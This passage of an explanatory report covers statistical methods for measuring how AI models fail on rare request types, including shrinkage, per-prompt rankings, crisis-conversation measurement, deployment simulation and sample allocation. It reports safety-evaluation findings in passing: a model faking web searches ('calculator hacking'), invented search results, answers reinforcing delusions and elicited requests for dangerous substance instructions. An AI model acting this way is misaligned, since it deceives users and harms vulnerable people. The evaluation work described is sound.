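The simplest form of pooling is shrinkage, which moves a type's observed result part of the way towards the average of the other types. Suppose the owner of the invented assistant has ten judged medicine answers, of which three failed. On other request types the failure rate averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. (The true rates for email, programming and contracts, 5%, 8% and 15%, would give roughly these figures.) Then

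pooled rate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × average of other types

w = A / (A + σ²)

In this example, the variance of the true rates between types, A, is 0.05² = 0.0025. The square of the observed rate's standard error, σ², is 0.30 × 0.70 / 10 = 0.021. This makes the weight w about 0.11 and the pooled rate about 12%. More judgements reduce σ² and give the observed rate more weight, as the next table shows for samples in which 30% of the answers fail.

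| Judged medicine answers | Weight on the observed rate | Pooled failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 12% |
| 30 | 0.26 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.54 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 28% |

The true failure rate for medicine is 30%, so pooling with only ten judgements has made the assistant's worst request type look almost average. The formula assumes that true rates are normally distributed around the average. Medicine is four standard deviations above it, and under that assumption only about one type in 30,000 would be that high. Ten judgements are too few to show that medicine is an exception, because a type with a true rate of 10% would have three or more failures about 7% of the time. It would have nine or more failures in 30 judgements only 0.2% of the time, so if medicine had nine, the owner should stop treating it as a typical type.

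The formula also breaks down when no answer fails, because σ² is then zero and the pooled rate is 0%. The owner can avoid this by calculating σ² from the average failure rate. With ten judgements per type, pooling then cuts the typical error from about 9 percentage points to about 4 for types that fit the assumed pattern. For medicine, it raises the typical error from 14.5 points to 16.

### How well pooling works on average

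*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested a more flexible version, mainly on multiple-choice questions answered by four small language models. A regression predicts a model's accuracy on each group of questions from the questions' wording, the model's confidence and the model's identity. The method then moves each group's estimate towards that prediction instead of one common average. The researchers drew small samples, in which some groups had only about ten questions, and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full data. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean squared error was on average 30% lower than with each group's sample accuracy alone, which makes the typical error about 16% smaller.

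Most of the regression's value came from the models' identities and confidence. Removing the information about question wording made little difference, and the predictions for each model were similar across tasks. The method mostly moved estimates for small groups towards the model's overall accuracy, so the experiment is weak evidence that pooling can be used to identify the topics on which a model performs poorly.

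The pooled 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than the separate ones, but they are designed to reach 95% coverage only on average over all groups. With 400 request types, the intervals for 20 could miss the true rate, and those 20 may well be the types that differ from the rest. Fogliato and colleagues warn that an evaluator who cares about only some groups should not try to minimise the average error over all of them.

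Exceptions can also disappear completely when evaluators refuse to pool. According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), evaluators tend to drop very small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". The paper's pooling method was considerably more accurate than separate estimates, especially for small groups.

Jung and colleagues found that many models perform consistently across categories, but Minimax-m1 ranks first in mathematics and 19th overall. If mathematics had been a rare category with a handful of votes, pooling votes across categories would have put the model's mathematics rank much closer to 19th.

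### A ranking for every prompt

Shrinkage needs a list of request types. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, the method that Frick and colleagues developed for Chatbot Arena, works from the text of the request, or prompt, and produces a separate ranking of models for each one. It has four steps:

1. Take a language model that can already follow instructions. The researchers used models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters.
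2. Replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a Bradley–Terry score for each model in the ranking.
3. Train the network on past votes. For each vote it reads the prompt, and the difference between the two competing models' scores gives the predicted chance that each wins. Training adjusts the network to make the actual votes more probable.
4. Give the trained network a new prompt. It outputs scores for all the ranked models, none of which has to answer the prompt.

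The largest training set had 1.5 million votes on 130 models. The third step pools the votes, because they all adjust the same network. If the network processes SQL and Python prompts in similar ways, votes on Python will affect the scores for SQL.

To rank models on a request type, the evaluator supplies a set of prompts of that type. The method predicts the win rate for every pair of models on each prompt, averages these rates across the prompts, and finds the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the averages. Averaging the models' scores across prompts instead could give the wrong winner. Suppose model B leads model A by 4 points on one prompt and trails by 1.5 on two others. B's average score is higher, but its predicted win rates are 98%, 18% and 18%, so it would win only 45% of the votes.

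One version of the method also learns from ties and "both are bad" votes. It compares the models with an imaginary bad model whose score is fixed at zero, so if every model scores low on a prompt, voters would probably reject both answers. An evaluator could use these scores to look for rare requests that no model handles well, which they cannot identify from an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking.

### What the tests covered

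Frick and colleagues tested Prompt-to-Leaderboard's category rankings on Chinese and mathematics. For each category, they fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking to votes held out of the network's training and compared its predicted win rates with Prompt-to-Leaderboard's. This reference ranking has its own chance error, so even a perfect method would not match it exactly. They therefore measured how closely an ordinary ranking fitted to the category's training votes matched the reference, and treated that as the best match one could expect. Prompt-to-Leaderboard came close to that level with 100 to 250 prompts, whereas they say ordinary regression needs thousands.

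The 100 to 250 prompts need no votes of their own, but the network had already learned from a training set with the same mix of requests, including many in Chinese and mathematics. The researchers needed large categories for this check because a reliable reference ranking takes many votes. The result shows that the network can use a few example prompts to summarise what it learned about a well-covered category, but it doesn't show how the network performs on a category with almost no votes. Even SQL may not have been rare enough to test this. At 0.6% of 1.5 million votes, SQL would have supplied about 9,000 training votes, more than an ordinary SQL ranking needs.

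The researchers also built a router, a program that sends each request to the model it expects to do best. They entered four versions on Chatbot Arena in January 2025 and collected 8,616 votes. The best version scored 1389, 25 points above the strongest single model, so it would win about 54% of votes against that model. When they compared each competitor's score in its worst category, the gap grew to 51 points, or about 57% of votes. The researchers say chance could explain why the best version, which used a 1.5-billion-parameter network, beat those with larger networks, so the 25-point lead may be somewhat overstated. The result is still good evidence that models' strengths differ between prompts in ways a network can learn. However, the Arena visitors' requests resembled those in the training data, and rare types had little influence on the overall score.

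LiveBench is a harder test of transfer, because its 1,000 questions did not come from the site's visitors and have objectively correct answers. The largest version of the router scored 59.3, against 59.2 for the best single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference is negligible, but an evaluator would not have known in advance which model to choose, and a ChatGPT model among the strongest on Chatbot Arena scored only 49.4. Some of what the network learned from votes therefore carried over to new questions, but these cover familiar subjects such as mathematics, coding and data analysis.

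### How many rank differences survive

Prompt-to-Leaderboard's scores come without uncertainty intervals, so an evaluator cannot tell a firm ranking for a rare prompt from a guess. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) uses a simpler formula for which intervals can be calculated. Each model has a basic score and an adjustment for each of ten prompt categories: code, creative writing, complexity, creativity, domain knowledge, problem solving, real world, specificity, technical accuracy and mathematics. If a prompt belongs to three categories, the model's score for it includes all three adjustments, and a vote on that prompt helps to estimate all three.

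The researchers selected ten models from a public Arena data set of about 140,000 votes and left out ties. They calculated an interval for the difference in score between each pair of models, then used Neuhof and Benjamini's method to derive each model's range of possible ranks.

For prompts that belong to only one category, this gives 100 rank intervals. Only two contain a single rank, placing Grok-4 first on specificity and Amazon's Nova Pro last on creativity. The intervals imply that the votes are enough to tell which of two models ranks higher in about 36% of comparisons. The share is 52% for code and 27% for problem solving, where eight of the ten models could be first. These are all broad categories in a large data set, so rarer ones would leave even more comparisons undecided.

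A second experiment shows how rankings can become unreliable where data are thin. Avelar Menendez and colleagues used about 55,000 votes to model how the scores of five models change with prompt length. For short prompts, the formula ranks Vicuna-7b, a small and early model, last. Above 455 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), it ranks Vicuna-7b first, even for prompts too long for that model to process. This happens because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship between length and score and extends the line to lengths where the votes provide little information. An evaluator can see the problem in the uncertainty intervals, which show that beyond 1,127 tokens each of the five models could hold any rank.

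Intervals don't show when a rare type is an exception within a broad category. If SQL and Python prompts both belong only to the code category, the formula gives them the same ranking and the same intervals. A model that is good at most code but unusually bad at SQL would still rank well for SQL, and more Python votes would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

### Tests on unseen subjects

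*LLM Router* (2026) tested six routers, which choose a model to answer each question, on subjects missing from their training data. The routers were trained on science, technology and mathematics questions and then chose models for questions in the humanities and social sciences. Their accuracy was 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points lower than that of the same routers trained on a full mix of subjects. GraphRouter did best with the full mix but had the largest drop, so a good result on familiar subjects is a poor guide to how well a router transfers to new ones.

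*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) reports larger failures on three tasks that the routers had never seen. GraphRouter averaged 52.5% and another router, RouterDC, averaged 44.6%, while always using the largest model would have scored 64.5%. On one of the tasks, both did worse than always using the smallest model. The paper's own method reached 66.1%, so failure on new tasks is not inevitable. RouterDC also handled new data better in *VL-RouterBench* (2025), a test with images, where its overall score fell only from 73.3 on familiar data sets to 68.9 on unseen ones.

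All three tests use benchmark questions instead of human votes, and the hidden subjects are not rare in ordinary use. The tests are evidence about transfer to a new subject, which is only part of the problem with rare requests.

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Bradley–Terry rankings to real votes in different languages, language families and task categories, and found that language made a large difference to the rankings. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. If such differences are real, rankings that pool votes across languages could mislead many users.

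The size of the differences is uncertain, because the researchers fitted each ranking and measured its accuracy on the same votes. They accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, although it takes at least 51 comparisons to link 52 models. A ranking that scores so many models can fit chance patterns in a small sample almost perfectly. Moondra and colleagues give an example from Italian creative writing, where the formula ranked four models although voters had compared them only as two separate pairs. The researchers also suggest a moderate form of pooling, in which a language with fewer than 50 votes uses the ranking of its language family.

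### Hiding votes to test a method

An evaluator can find out how well pooling would work by making a common request type artificially rare. Fogliato and colleagues did this with accuracy when they reduced groups to about ten questions, and the same approach works for rankings:

1. Choose a type with plenty of votes, say 6,000, and set half of them aside at random as a reference. Keep repeated or nearly identical prompts in the same half.
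2. From the other half, keep only as many votes as the rare type has, say 30, and hide the rest.
3. Train the pooling method again on the 30 votes and all the votes on other types.
4. Predict the win rate of every pair of models on the chosen type, and measure the average distance from the win rates in the reference ranking.
5. Repeat with other types and other random selections.

The evaluator should retrain the method each time, because a network that has already learned from the hidden votes would look better than it is. It is better to compare win rates than ranks, since two nearly equal models can swap ranks without affecting users.

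The distance means little without a comparison. The overall ranking and a ranking from the 30 votes alone show what the evaluator could achieve without pooling, and a ranking from all 3,000 votes, hidden and kept, shows the best match to expect. If the pooled ranking is no closer to the reference than the overall ranking is, the method has provided no useful information about the type. The evaluator should also check the worst result among the types tested, because a good average can include poor results for a few types, such as medicine.

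If the rare type isn't closely related to any common type, the evaluator should also hide votes on types related to the test type. Hiding SQL votes while keeping thousands on other database languages would make the test too easy. Even a careful test may be too optimistic, because developers have probably trained their models on more examples of the subjects people often ask about. A method that fails on artificially rare types is unlikely to work on real ones, but even if it passes, it could still fail on a type as unusual as the assistant's medicine questions.

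## How are rare but dangerous requests measured?

A dangerous answer can be rare because few people make the request that leads to it, or because many people make the request but the model nearly always answers safely. Medicine questions are a rare request for the invented assistant, making up 0.5% of traffic, but 30% of its answers to them fail. Suppose the assistant also gives one programmer in 50,000 a command that deletes their files. This is a rare failure on a common request.

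The owner needs different samples for medicine questions and file-deleting commands. Once the owner has found the medicine questions, judging 100 answers to them gives the failure rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. But 10,000 judged programming answers would probably include no file-deleting command. By the rule of three, the owner would need about 150,000 programming answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one, far more than people could judge.

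### A rare request: conversations about a mental health crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The shares of messages are smaller, at 0.05% for explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.01% for psychosis or mania. To estimate how many crisis messages a random sample will contain, an evaluator needs the shares of messages, because a user who sends a hundred messages in a week counts as a crisis user even if only one of them shows such signs.

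OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures considerably. False alarms can outnumber the real cases, as with data analysis on ChatGPT. If 1 message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages, the measured share will be about eleven times the true one. Reviewers can correct for false alarms by reading a sample of the flagged messages. Counting the missed cases is much harder, because a million messages would contain only 10 of them.

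OpenAI published percentages, and others converted them into numbers of people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives 1.2 million people a week for suicidal planning and 560,000 for psychosis or mania, which implies 800 million weekly users. A journal article by Bentley (2026) cites the 1.2 million as OpenAI's own figure. The number looks more precise than it is, since OpenAI gives no margin of error for the 0.15% behind it.

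More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI by writing ideal answers, analysing and rating the models' answers, and advising on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations, including 677 on mental health emergencies, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Messages about psychosis or mania make up 0.01% of traffic, so OpenAI would have had to draw almost 7 million messages at random to find 677 of them.

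The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. OpenAI does not say how many answers the clinicians judged undesirable, so the agreement expected by chance is unknown. If each clinician judged a fifth of the answers undesirable at random, two of them would agree 68% of the time.

OpenAI also uses an automatic judge to grade the models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The company built these tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The next table compares the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with the October update, on the tests and in real traffic.

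| Area | Failures on the test, August | Failures on the test, October | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 50% | 3% | 94% | 80% |

In two of the three areas, the improvement looks larger on the test than in traffic. Part of the difference probably comes from how OpenAI chose the conversations. If an evaluator collects cases that a model got wrong, that model will score badly on them, and almost any change will look like an improvement.

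Multiplying the test's 9% failure rate by 1.2 million users would also probably overstate how many suicidal people the October model fails each week. The result would be 108,000, but OpenAI selected the test conversations because models tend to fail on them, and most real conversations are probably easier. If 5% of real crisis conversations were as hard as the test and the model failed on 0.5% of the rest, the overall failure rate would be 0.05 × 9% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 0.9%, and the model would fail about 11,000 people a week. If half of the real conversations were as hard as the test, it would fail about 57,000. The test results don't show which estimate is closer to the truth. To find out, OpenAI would have to draw crisis conversations at random from its traffic and have clinicians grade the answers.

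### What OpenAI has added since

Neither OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) nor its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) gives a new estimate of how common these conversations are. In September, NPR (2026) still based its estimate of more than a million weekly users on the 2025 data. ChatGPT had grown to over a billion weekly users by then, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the 0.15% figure still held.

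OpenAI's updates are mostly about new tests. In May, it reported that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. It did not publish the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. More recently, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI said that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. At the 99% rate, a conversation with 50 responses would still have about a 40% chance of containing at least one lapse if lapses were independent. Lapses probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make that chance smaller.

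OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and relationships as well as emergencies. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that 28.3% of the test's 1,215 synthetic conversations are emergencies. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote grading criteria and a third reviewed them, but a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, applies the criteria. The developers warn that the mix of topics does not match how often those topics come up on ChatGPT.

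That mismatch is useful for studying emergencies, because a test with a more ordinary mix contains very few. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined the 332 conversations about mental health in HealthBench, OpenAI's general health test. About 15 of them (4.5%) involve suicidal crises and about 3 (0.9%) involve psychosis. A model's HealthBench score covers 5,000 conversations, so it provides almost no evidence of how the model responds to psychosis.

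Outside researchers can build targeted tests too. In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. To make the simulations more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real users seek mental health support. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes had trouble with fiction and role-play about suicide. The tests found weaknesses in the models but did not measure how many users are affected.

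### A rare failure: replaying old conversations with a new model

For rare failures, OpenAI has developed a method called Deployment Simulation, which estimates how often a new model will misbehave before the public can use it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw random user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic. Keep the conversation up to each message and delete everything after it.
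2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Have an automatic judge, GPT-5 Thinking, check each answer for every tracked behaviour. The share of answers that show a behaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to the new model's real traffic and compare.

The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involve forbidden content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and nine are forms of dishonesty or similar faults, such as inventing the results of a web search. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, and they used these mainly to check their forecast for that model. The other 600,000 were split equally among three earlier models. The sample excludes business customers, conversations with attached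 files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

OpenAI already had a set of hard prompts from real traffic that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with these prompts on nine kinds of forbidden content across three model releases, for 27 cases in total. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

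Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. The sample of 13 cases is also small, and the researchers finalized only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcomes. Across all 13 cases, however, the hard prompts were never right when the simulation was wrong.

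The simulation had more difficulty beating a simpler forecast, which assumes that each behaviour's rate stays the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that the simulation would do better. For GPT-5.4, it was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. It was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but the no-change forecast is bound to do badly on large changes, and an evaluator cannot know beforehand which behaviours will change that much.

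In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the replay software and the live product. To isolate this problem, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and estimated that a perfect replay would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

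The forecasts for mental health were closer. The simulation predicted 5.5 unsafe answers about self-harm per 100,000, and the real rate was 3.7. It predicted 3.1 answers per 100,000 that reinforced delusional or manic beliefs, and the real rate was 5.2. Dividing the 5.2 by the 10 messages per 100,000 that showed signs of psychosis or mania in 2025 would not give the share of answers to such users that are harmful, because the two numbers come from different classifiers, models and groups of users. To measure a failure rate for these users, an evaluator has to grade the answers to the same messages it counted.

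### How rare a failure the replay can find

OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a replay of 200,000 conversations would contain one case on average, and 37% of such replays would contain none. On a service with 2.6 billion messages a day, as ChatGPT had in June 2025, there would still be 13,000 such failures a day.

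The lowest detectable rate is higher for misbehaviour that nobody has thought to track. Williams and colleagues assume their automatic search will detect a new behaviour only if it appears at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could therefore rule out only new behaviours that occur more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. The search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence of how sensitive the search is.

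The replay does not replace a targeted sample of rare requests either. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, 200,000 replayed conversations will include only about 20 such cases.

False alarms can also distort low rates. If the automatic judge wrongly flagged one answer in 50,000, it would add 2 cases per 100,000, a large share of a rate of 3.7. Using the same judge before and after release helps show whether a rate has risen or fallen, but both rates can still be wrong.

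### The same test with public conversations

Outside evaluators do not have ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat test correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, while guessing would be right in 50%.

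Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the test on more models and found that 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For six behaviours related to tool use or long tasks, the errors were about 37 times those of the other categories. WildChat's conversations are mostly short, and 3% of the sample contained only a greeting. An outside evaluator can use such data to see roughly which failures are common in ordinary chat, but should not rely on it for a model that edits files or searches the web.

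### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A test of 1,000 requests may produce no failures even if a million would produce several. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same requests by estimating how likely each one is to cause a failure. A model's answers vary between attempts, so each request has some probability p of producing the bad behaviour, which the researchers call its elicitation probability. An evaluator can estimate p by having the model answer the same request many times. If the bad behaviour is one exact answer, the evaluator can instead calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

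Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest p. To forecast how high p will go in a larger set, Jones and colleagues convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let Q(n) be the score that only one request in n exceeds. For large n, a result from the statistics of extreme values suggests a straight-line relationship:

ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

The researchers find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, and then extend the line to larger n. The forecast probability for the riskiest of n requests is

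p = e^(−e^(−Q(n))), where Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

In practice, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has a p of at least 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. Then −ln p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, which is two thirds of its previous value. To forecast larger numbers of requests, we multiply by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase.

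| Number of requests | −ln p | Probability for the riskiest request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | forecast |

The total risk can be high even if each request carries little risk. If p is the chance that a request gets a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all requests. For 100,000 requests that each have a p of 1 in 100,000, that chance is 63%.

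Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests about each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, the researchers forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time.

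Most of these probabilities were tiny because each concerned one exact wording of an answer, so an error of a factor of 50 is less serious than it sounds. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. The average error was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest p would exceed 50%. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than about three powers of ten. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion would require extrapolating by six, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

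### When users ask something new

The formula assumes that later requests come from the same mix as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the mix changes, and they point out that people who try to misuse a model may adapt to its answers.

The forecast can fail even if the mix stays the same. Suppose one request in 10,000 belongs to a dangerous type that the model handles badly. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of that type. The ten highest scores would all come from other types, so the line fitted to them would not account for the dangerous one. An evaluator who already suspects such a type can collect requests of that type and forecast them separately.

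Deployment Simulation similarly depends on old traffic. If a company adds a tool that lets its assistant book appointments, none of the old conversations will contain a request to use it. Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. They suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

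The owner of the hypothetical assistant could use all three designs for medicine questions. A random sample of traffic shows how often people ask them. If a pharmacist grades a random selection of the answers, the owner can also estimate how many bad ones users receive. A set of difficult questions about drug interactions shows whether an update handles them better, but not how many users will notice. Sampling many answers to each medicine question lets the owner forecast how likely the riskiest question in the next million requests is to produce a lethal dosage. The owner then has to check that forecast against new traffic, especially after adding a feature or gaining a new group of users.

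## How should a limited number of human judgements be divided?

People must judge the answers in both random samples of traffic and sets of difficult questions, and few evaluators can pay for as many judgements as they would like. Suppose the owner of the invented assistant can afford 2,000. If the owner draws conversations at random, only about ten will concern medicine. The owner could instead sort the logged requests by type and then choose how many answers of each type people will judge.

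### Five ways to divide 2,000 judgements

Let W be a type's traffic share, σ the standard deviation of its grades and n the number of its answers that people judge. If the owner picks answers at random within each type, the overall failure rate has

standard error = √(sum over all types of W²σ²/n)

For pass-or-fail grades, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.22 for email editing and 0.46 for medicine. One more judgement of a type reduces the sum by about W²σ²/n². If this reduction is larger for one type than for another, the owner can make the average more precise by moving a judgement from the second type to the first. The average is therefore most precise when the reductions are equal, which happens when n is proportional to W × σ. This division is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934.

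The table compares it with four other rules. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Rule | Email | Programming | Contracts | Medicine | Standard error, average | Standard error, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic share | 1,200 | 700 | 90 | 10 | 0.55 | 14.5 |
| Neyman allocation | 1,071 | 778 | 132 | 19 | 0.55 | 10.5 |
| Square root of traffic share | 939 | 718 | 257 | 86 | 0.56 | 4.9 |
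| Equal division | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0.73 | 2.0 |
| Neyman, medicine failures count 100 times | 556 | 403 | 68 | 973 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise average possible, but it leaves medicine with only 19 judgements because medicine's failure rate hardly affects the average.

The square-root rule cuts medicine's standard error by two thirds compared with division by traffic. The average is then as precise as about 1,920 judgements divided by traffic would make it, so the owner loses the equivalent of 80 judgements. Suppose we also pick a request at random and measure the squared error in the estimated failure rate for its type. If σ were the same for every type, the square-root rule would minimize the average of that squared error.

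Equal division improves the estimate for medicine further but makes the average much less precise. The owner would need about 3,460 equally divided judgements to estimate the average as precisely as with 2,000 divided in proportion to traffic. The results of equal division also depend on how finely the owner has split the requests. With 400 types, each would get five of the 2,000 judgements.

In the last row, a medicine failure counts as much as 100 failures of any other type. Medicine then accounts for about 70% of the total harm, and Neyman allocation gives it almost half of the judgements. Contract questions have no extra weight, so they get only 68 judgements, fewer than if the judgements were divided by traffic.

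These rules assume that every judgement costs the same. When costs differ, the best number of judgements of each type for a fixed budget is proportional to W × σ / √c, where c is the cost of one judgement of that type. At equal prices, the harm-weighted rule gives about 95 medicine grades for every 100 judgements on other types. If a pharmacist's grade costs 25 times as much as an ordinary one, the 95 falls to about 19.

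### Recovering the average from an uneven sample

The owner can't estimate the overall failure rate just by counting failures in an uneven sample. The true rate across all traffic is 6.6%, but about 169 of the 2,000 answers (8.4%) would fail under the square-root rule, and 18.1% would fail in the harm-weighted sample. Both samples contain too many requests of the types that fail most often.

As with uneven thumbs ratings, the owner can correct this by weighting each type's failure rate by its traffic share, which brings the result back to 6.6%. Weighting the individual judgements has the same effect. Medicine makes up 4.3% of the judgements under the square-root rule but 0.5% of the traffic, so each medicine judgement gets a weight of 0.12. Each email judgement gets a weight of 1.28. An evaluator can use the same weights for pairwise votes when fitting the Bradley–Terry model.

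Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove that this estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped and the judgements divided, provided that each group gets at least one judgement. Every answer in a group is equally likely to be selected, so each group's sample average is correct on average, and so is the weighted sum of these averages.

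The proof requires random selection within each type. If the owner picks the medicine questions that led to complaints, no weighting by type will make them representative. Errors in the traffic shares matter less. If the owner put medicine's share of traffic at 1% instead of the true 0.5%, and underestimated email's share by the same amount, the average would move by 0.13 points, less than a quarter of its standard error.

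### Learning where the answers vary

Neyman allocation uses each type's standard deviation, which the owner doesn't know before people have judged the answers. For pass-or-fail grades, a rough guess is usually good enough, because failure rates from 5% to 50% give standard deviations from 0.22 to 0.50. That is a little more than a factor of two, while the traffic shares in the example differ by a factor of 120.

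Two-stage sampling replaces the guess with a pilot. People judge a few answers of each type, and the owner uses the results to estimate the standard deviations and divide the remaining judgements. This can go badly wrong if the pilot finds no failures. If email edits fail 5% of the time, a pilot of ten has a 60% chance of containing no failures. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so email edits get no more judgements, even though they make up 60% of the traffic. With only ten email judgements, the standard error of the overall average would be about 4 points.

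*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) introduces an adaptive rule that avoids this. The rule starts with at least two judgements per group, then adds one at a time to the group with the largest expected gain in precision. To calculate that gain, it uses a plausible variance drawn at random, rather than the estimated variance, from a range that narrows as the group's data accumulate. The draw for a group with few judgements will sometimes be high, so the group will receive another judgement even if its pilot contained no failures.

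In a simulation with five groups whose error rates ranged from 2% to 35%, the rule's mean squared error stayed within about 15% of the error from an ideal division based on the true variances. Equal division gave an error 36% to 49% above the ideal. Two-stage sampling after a small pilot gave 4 to 38 times the ideal error, and a greedy rule that updated its estimates after every judgement but treated them as exact gave 5 to 79 times the ideal error.

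Morikawa and colleagues also compared the methods on real data, using a classifier's errors on public comments grouped by the classifier's confidence. With 2,000 labels, the ideal division gives 703 to the least confident fifth. Their rule gave it 695, and the greedy rule gave it 1,506. Two-stage sampling did worse relative to the ideal division as the number of labels grew. Its squared error was 1.3 times the ideal at 100 labels and 15.7 times at 2,000. If a group receives no judgements in the second stage, the error in its pilot estimate remains, however many judgements the other groups receive.

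In other simulations, with outcomes on a continuous scale, even the greedy rule was nearly ideal after a pilot of five per group. Pass-or-fail grades with low failure rates need a larger pilot, as the ten email edits show. Setting a minimum number of judgements for every type removes most of the risk. It also suits evaluators who receive grades in batches, whereas with the adaptive rule they need each result before they can choose the next answer to grade.

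### When a model guides the sampling

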